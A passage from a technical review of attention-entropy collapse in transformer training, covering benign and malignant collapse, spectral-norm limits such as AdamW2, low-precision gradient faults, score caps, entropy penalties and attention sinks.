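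The key step is short. For every token, s_j e^(−a_j) equals 1/Z, where Z is the softmax denominator. The difference e^(−a_j) − e^(−a_0) between token j and the leading token 0 therefore grows at the rate γ(u_0 − u_j)/Z, which is always positive. From this one can show that

s_j/s_0 ≤ 1/(1 + δG/p)

where δ is the smallest initial gap between any two of the u_j, and G is the integral of γ over training time t. G grows in proportion to log t, so the ratio goes to zero, though very slowly. With two tokens, the equations imply that it eventually falls roughly as 1/(log t)². Training for a million units of time instead of a thousand then makes the ratio only about four times smaller.

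This is very different from the sudden collapse in failed runs. In the theorem, the loss also goes to zero, so a one-hot row is the end point of successful training. The theorem could not have predicted a divergence either, because it assumes infinitely small steps, which never overshoot.

The effect depends on the loss and the normalisation. With squared error, γ vanishes faster, G stays finite and attention sharpens only part of the way, though it sharpens more on regression problems that converge slowly. Applying a sigmoid or ReLU to each score separately removed the effect, because scores were no longer measured against an average. Squaring the scores and dividing by their total could still produce one-hot rows, so the exponential isn't essential.

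A real head is more constrained than this model because it uses the same query and key matrices to compute scores for every input, and the same values for many queries. The proof also assumes that the loss gradient keeps pointing along β, which real losses don't guarantee. The theorem is best read as explaining why low entropy is common, including in heads that don't need it.

### Benign and malignant collapse

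Qi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup*, trained vision transformers on ImageNet and small GPT models on web text. Without warmup, training failed and the models' attention entropy fell to almost zero. At the same time, the largest singular value of the query-key matrix W_Q W_Kᵀ, which had been rising gradually, shot up.

| Model | Successful run | Failed run |
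|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | levelled off near 16,000 | 200,000 or more |
| GPT | levelled off near 60 | 20,000 |

The vision figures come from a successful ViT-L and a failed ViT-B, which differ in size. Even so, a normal value for one kind of model is close to the value in a failed model of another kind, so no single threshold separates successful runs from failed ones.

Some heads in healthy runs also had near-zero entropy. In these heads, each token attended almost entirely to itself, so the attention matrix was close to the identity. Qi and colleagues call this benign collapse. The head then only applies a fixed linear map to each token, which wastes the head but doesn't crash the model. In malignant collapse, nearly all tokens attend to the same few tokens, so the attention matrix has low rank as well as low entropy.

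A simplified calculation shows how benign collapse can arise. Suppose W_Q W_Kᵀ is symmetric with 64 eigenvalues of 1 and the rest zero, and the token vectors are random with unit variance. After division by √64, a token's score with itself averages 8, while its scores with other tokens average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. With 197 tokens, about 90% of each token's attention then goes to itself.

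The two patterns have the same entropy, so average entropy, which most studies track, can't distinguish them. Only malignant collapse gives the attention matrix a large spectral norm, which can amplify the gradients that flow through the values.

Qi and colleagues attribute malignant collapse to what they call spectral energy concentration. In a crashed model, fewer than 10 of a head's 64 directions accounted for nearly all of the sum of the squared singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ, whereas in a successful model the sum was spread over all 64. Their theorem is that if the token matrix and the query-key matrix both have low rank, and the query-key matrix has a few very large singular values, then attention will probably have low entropy and low rank.

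The proof assumes that softmax doesn't raise the rank much, which isn't always true. For example, if eight token vectors are spaced evenly around a unit circle and the query-key matrix multiplies every vector in that plane by a large number c, the token matrix and the query-key matrix both have rank 2. The score between two tokens is c times the cosine of the angle between them, so each token scores highest with itself. As c grows, attention approaches the eight-by-eight identity matrix, which has rank 8. This is benign collapse under the conditions that the theorem gives for malignant collapse, so the paper's measurements are better evidence than its theorem.

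### Restraining the updates

The group's remedy, AdamW2, is AdamW with a limit on how fast a weight matrix's spectral norm can grow. By Weyl's inequality, an update can raise that norm by at most the update's own spectral norm. AdamW2 estimates both norms by power iteration. If the learning rate times the update's norm exceeds a small fraction τ of the matrix's norm, AdamW2 lowers the learning rate for that matrix until the two are equal.

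For example, suppose τ is 0.004, the matrix has a norm of 2, the update has a norm of 50 and the learning rate is 0.001. The step would have a norm of 0.05, but the limit is 0.008, so AdamW2 cuts the learning rate to 0.00016.

| Model | AdamW with warmup | AdamW2 without warmup |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, accuracy | 80.22% | 80.58% |
| ViT-L, accuracy | 81.65% | 81.82% |
| Swin-S, accuracy | 83.02% | 83.14% |
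| Swin-B, accuracy | 83.48% | 83.44% |
| GPT-S, loss | 2.848 | 2.840 |

Swin is a vision transformer that computes attention within local windows. The differences are small, but the standard models crashed without warmup, so the limit clearly replaced warmup. No update exceeded the limit in the later epochs, so it changed updates only earlier in training.

AdamW2 slows growth without capping it. At τ = 0.004, a matrix's norm could still grow 54-fold in 1,000 steps, and the algorithm set no limit on how far entropy could fall. These models still trained well, which suggests that the speed of the change matters more than how sharp attention can become. But the published algorithm isn't specific to W_Q and W_K. A run that limited only those two matrices would show whether it was their growth that needed restraining.

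### Faults in low-precision arithmetic

In *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a fault while training GPT-2 small on web text. They used their own version of FlashAttention, the standard GPU method for computing attention block by block while keeping running totals. FlashAttention normally keeps these totals in 32-bit numbers, but their version used BF16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. All six runs with BF16 totals diverged within 1,400 steps, while two runs with 32-bit totals were still healthy when they ended at step 4,900.

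The rounding errors do their harm in the backward pass. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to a head's output o_i for query i. The gradient for one score is

P_ij (g_i·v_j − g_i·o_i)

FlashAttention calculates g_i·o_i from the stored output. If rounding makes it too large by ε, the gradient for each score in the row is wrong by −εP_ij, and the gradient for the query is wrong by −ε times the attention-weighted average key, divided by √d. The gradient for the values doesn't use g_i·o_i, so this error doesn't affect the gradient for W_V.

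The formula also suggests how scores could keep growing after attention has saturated. In a one-hot row, the correct gradient for every score is zero, but any remaining error ε still passes in full to the gradient of the leading token's score, and from there to the gradients of the query and key that produced it. The error in the query's gradient grows with the key's norm.

The errors do damage only if they accumulate. A thousand errors of equal size and the same sign add up to 1,000 times one error, while a thousand with random signs typically add up to about 32 times one error. The group tested this by injecting the errors into training runs. All five runs with unaltered errors diverged, but none of four runs diverged when the group randomised the sign of each element and kept its size the same.

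To find where the errors caused divergence, the group computed each gradient twice, with and without the fault, and used the clean version for only part of the network. Across four architectures, none of eight runs diverged when the queries and keys received clean gradients, while seven of eight diverged when the feed-forward layers received them instead.

Training also failed when the fault was outside the queries and keys. Rounding only the gradients of the feed-forward or value matrices to four bits still made the norm of W_Q grow uncontrollably, and all four runs diverged. With QK-Norm, none of four runs diverged, even though the gradients were still rounded.

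The group then removed the component of each update along the three strongest directions of W_Q and W_K, and rescaled the rest to the update's original size. This kept the norm of W_Q at 15 or below, and none of four runs diverged in 15,900 steps. Removing an equally large component along other directions let the norm rise to between 237 and 491. Two of those four runs diverged, as did all four new runs that repeated the other two for longer. This is strong evidence that growth along a few query-key directions drives these failures.

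### Rescues at the same moment

The most informative test intervened in runs that were already failing. The group averaged each query's largest attention score within each layer and intervened when the highest layer average passed 30. One intervention shrank the queries and keys whenever their lengths allowed a score above 30. It rescaled the vectors themselves, whereas QK-Clip rescales the weight matrices. The intervention rescued both seeds, which finished with training losses of 3.67 and 3.70.

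Changing how softmax is computed did not rescue the runs. Programs prevent overflow by subtracting the same number from all the scores in a row before exponentiating them. The choice of number makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it affects rounding. The "dynamic maximum" method chooses it to avoid biased rounding errors. With this change, one run got stuck at a loss of 6.45 and the other diverged, ending at 8.07. Cutting the learning rate tenfold at the same point in training also failed.

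A larger test with four seeds shows that the remedy can act inside softmax and doesn't have to act on queries and keys. Xie and colleagues tested a cap that replaces each score s with 30 tanh(s/30), and a version that gives the same capped scores but leaves out the derivative of tanh in the backward pass.

| Change after the trigger | Runs that diverged | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 4 | not compared |
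| Clip queries and keys | 0 of 4 | 3.51 to 3.60 |
| Cap the scores with tanh | 0 of 4 | 3.50 to 3.58 |
| Same cap without its derivative | 4 of 4 | 8.9 to 11.3 |
| Dynamic maximum | 4 of 4 | 8.2 to 9.4 |

The tanh cap sits inside softmax and works as well as clipping. Its derivative is 1 − tanh²(s/30), which is 1 for a score of 0, 0.07 for a score of 60 and 0.01 for a score of 90, so almost no gradient flows back through large scores to the queries and keys. Clipping also reduces this gradient. If it shrinks every score to a tenth, a change in the original query changes the scores by only a tenth as much as before.

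The dynamic maximum does neither. By the time it took effect, the average top score in one layer had reached between 90 and 440, so preventing further rounding errors probably came too late to help.

The two caps allow the cleanest comparison in this literature between the effects of entropy and gradients. At the moment they switch on, both give the same scores, and therefore the same attention weights and entropy. They differ only in the gradient that reaches the queries and keys, and only the cap that reduces this gradient saves the run. So limiting how sharp attention can be is not enough to rescue these runs.

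Leaving out the cap's derivative gives the optimiser an incorrect gradient, so it keeps pushing scores that the cap has already flattened. This may cause damage of its own. The group did not measure attention entropy, and all the rescue runs used the same artificial fault.

Large weights and large scores alone did not make runs fail. With QK-Norm, models trained for 60,000 steps while the norm of W_Q reached 46.5, far above the values at which unprotected runs had diverged. A run without any fault also passed the trigger of 30 and remained stable, though its final validation loss was 3.60, compared with 3.37 for a matching run in which QK-Norm switched on at the trigger.

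Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, also damaged the precision of the attention gradients, but in a larger model with 8 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active for each token. With the most severe fault, the loss began to rise near step 19,000. By step 15,000, changes to the query-key matrix were already concentrated in fewer directions than in a healthy run, while the loss was still falling and benchmark accuracy still improving. The concentration is therefore not just a by-product of the loss spike. It is less certain that ordinary failures follow the same sequence, since these experiments also began with a deliberate fault.

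### Steering entropy directly

*TQL* describes an intervention that, unlike these, sets the entropy directly. It is used in offline reinforcement learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of recorded actions. The transformer estimates the total future reward of an action in a given situation. It learns partly from a delayed copy of its own estimates, so its errors can feed back into its training targets.

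Larger models did worse. On one set of simulated robot tasks, the success rate fell from 46% to 6% as the model grew from 0.4 million to 26 million parameters. Attention entropy also fell, and the estimated rewards began to change abruptly between similar actions.

The remedy adds −αH to the loss for each layer, where H is the layer's attention entropy, so that higher entropy lowers the loss. The strength α automatically rises when entropy is below a chosen target and shrinks towards zero when entropy is above it. The method therefore works as a soft floor, pushing entropy up but never down. Each layer has its own α, with a separate one for the token that produces the final estimate.

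The target starts at 80% of the maximum entropy, and the group then tunes it for each set of tasks. With 50 tokens, that starting target is about 3.1, the entropy of attention spread evenly over 23 tokens.

With this control, the success rate rose by a relative 43% from the smallest model to the largest. Earlier methods got about 11% worse on average over the same range. The 26-million-parameter model succeeded on 67% of attempts at the robot tasks above and 40% across all 25 tasks, compared with 34% for the best earlier method. These figures are averages over only three seeds, and results varied widely between tasks.

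Removing the entropy term caused a large drop in performance. A fixed reward for high entropy, with no target, helped much less than the adjustable version, which makes sense if a model needs to select some tokens over others. Using a single α for all layers and tokens also did worse than using separate values.

This is the most direct evidence that raising entropy can help, but it doesn't isolate the effect of entropy. The easiest way to reduce the penalty is to keep the scores close together, which also restrains the queries and keys and changes their gradients. The study doesn't report the norms of W_Q and W_K. In the scaling comparison, the plain transformer also lacked learned markers distinguishing tokens that describe the situation from those that describe the action. A better control would penalise large scores without referring to entropy and test whether performance recovers equally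 well.

The group also computed entropy from attention weights averaged over all the heads in a layer, not for each head separately. The largest model has 32 heads per layer. If each head put all its weight on a different token, every head would have an entropy of zero, but the layer's entropy would be log 32 ≈ 3.5, above the target of 3.0 for the robot tasks.

The penalty can thus succeed by making heads attend to different tokens, without making any of them less sharp. The near-zero entropy in the failing models means that their heads were sharp and also attended to the same few tokens. This is closer to malignant than to benign collapse, and the penalty may correct this overlap.

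### Attention sinks in stable models

Low entropy does not seem to be dangerous in itself. Large language models have many low-entropy attention sinks, as Gu and colleagues found in LLaMA3-8B, yet they can still be trained to completion.

A strong sink even fits the description of malignant collapse, because when nearly every query attends to the first token, the attention matrix has low entropy and a rank close to one. That pattern alone therefore can't crash a model. The size of the scores may be a better guide. Among 1,024 tokens, a sink needs a score only about 9 higher than the others to hold 90% of the weight, while the top scores in the failing low-precision runs averaged 90 or more in at least one layer.

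The polarisation theorem gives one explanation of how sinks form. If every position needs the same output from a head, such as a constant bias, gradient flow drives every attention row towards the token whose value helped most at the start. All the rows therefore settle on the same token, even though attention spread over many tokens would work just as well.

Varre and colleagues tested this in two-layer transformers, using sequences in which most tokens were random and impossible to predict, so a head had nothing useful to retrieve at those positions. They counted a head as a sink if it gave the first token over 90% of its weight at those positions. Sinks were more common with attention functions that keep all weights positive and make them sum to one than with functions that lack either property. In two 7-billion-parameter language models, softmax heads also gave their top token a larger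 share of the total weight than sigmoid heads did.

This kind of concentration can still make a model fragile in use. The group trained classifiers on sequences in which every token revealed the correct class, so the model could have relied on all of them. In a softmax model with one layer and one head, changing a single token could easily reverse the prediction. Adding heads and layers reduced this weakness, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

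### Diffuse attention and fragile training

In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that training was fragile at the opposite end of the entropy scale. They used reinforcement learning to improve the mathematical reasoning of Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter language model. They measured the attention entropy of each token in the model's answers, averaged over the heads of one middle layer, and then trained on only a fifth of the tokens in each answer.

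| Tokens used for training | Average accuracy on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All | 34.4% |
| Random fifth | 33.7% |
| Most concentrated attention | 31.7% |
| Most diffuse attention | 22.1% |

Training on the tokens with the most diffuse attention broke down in five of eight runs, with very short answers, unstable answer lengths or degenerate reasoning. Training on the tokens with the most concentrated attention was stable, but it stopped improving earlier than training on all tokens. Training on a random fifth of the tokens worked almost as well as training on all of them, so the breakdowns weren't simply due to using fewer tokens.

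Gradients from the concentrated tokens at first roughly matched the direction of the gradient from all tokens, with a cosine of about 0.7. Gradients from the diffuse tokens were often large but erratic in direction. They were still useful, as the three surviving runs trained on them averaged 35.8%, although that average is inflated because it excludes the failed runs. Li and colleagues got their best result, 37.4%, by training on all tokens and gradually shifting the emphasis from concentrated to diffuse ones.

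The study selected tokens by their attention but didn't change the attention itself. Tokens with diffuse attention may differ in other ways, such as their role in the argument, and those differences could explain the erratic gradients. The group did rule out the token's position in the answer and the model's uncertainty about the next token as simpler explanations. The breakdowns also affected answer quality during reinforcement learning, which is a different failure from exploding scores in pretraining. They are good evidence that high entropy isn't a general sign of healthy training, but they don't show that making attention more diffuse would destabilise a model.
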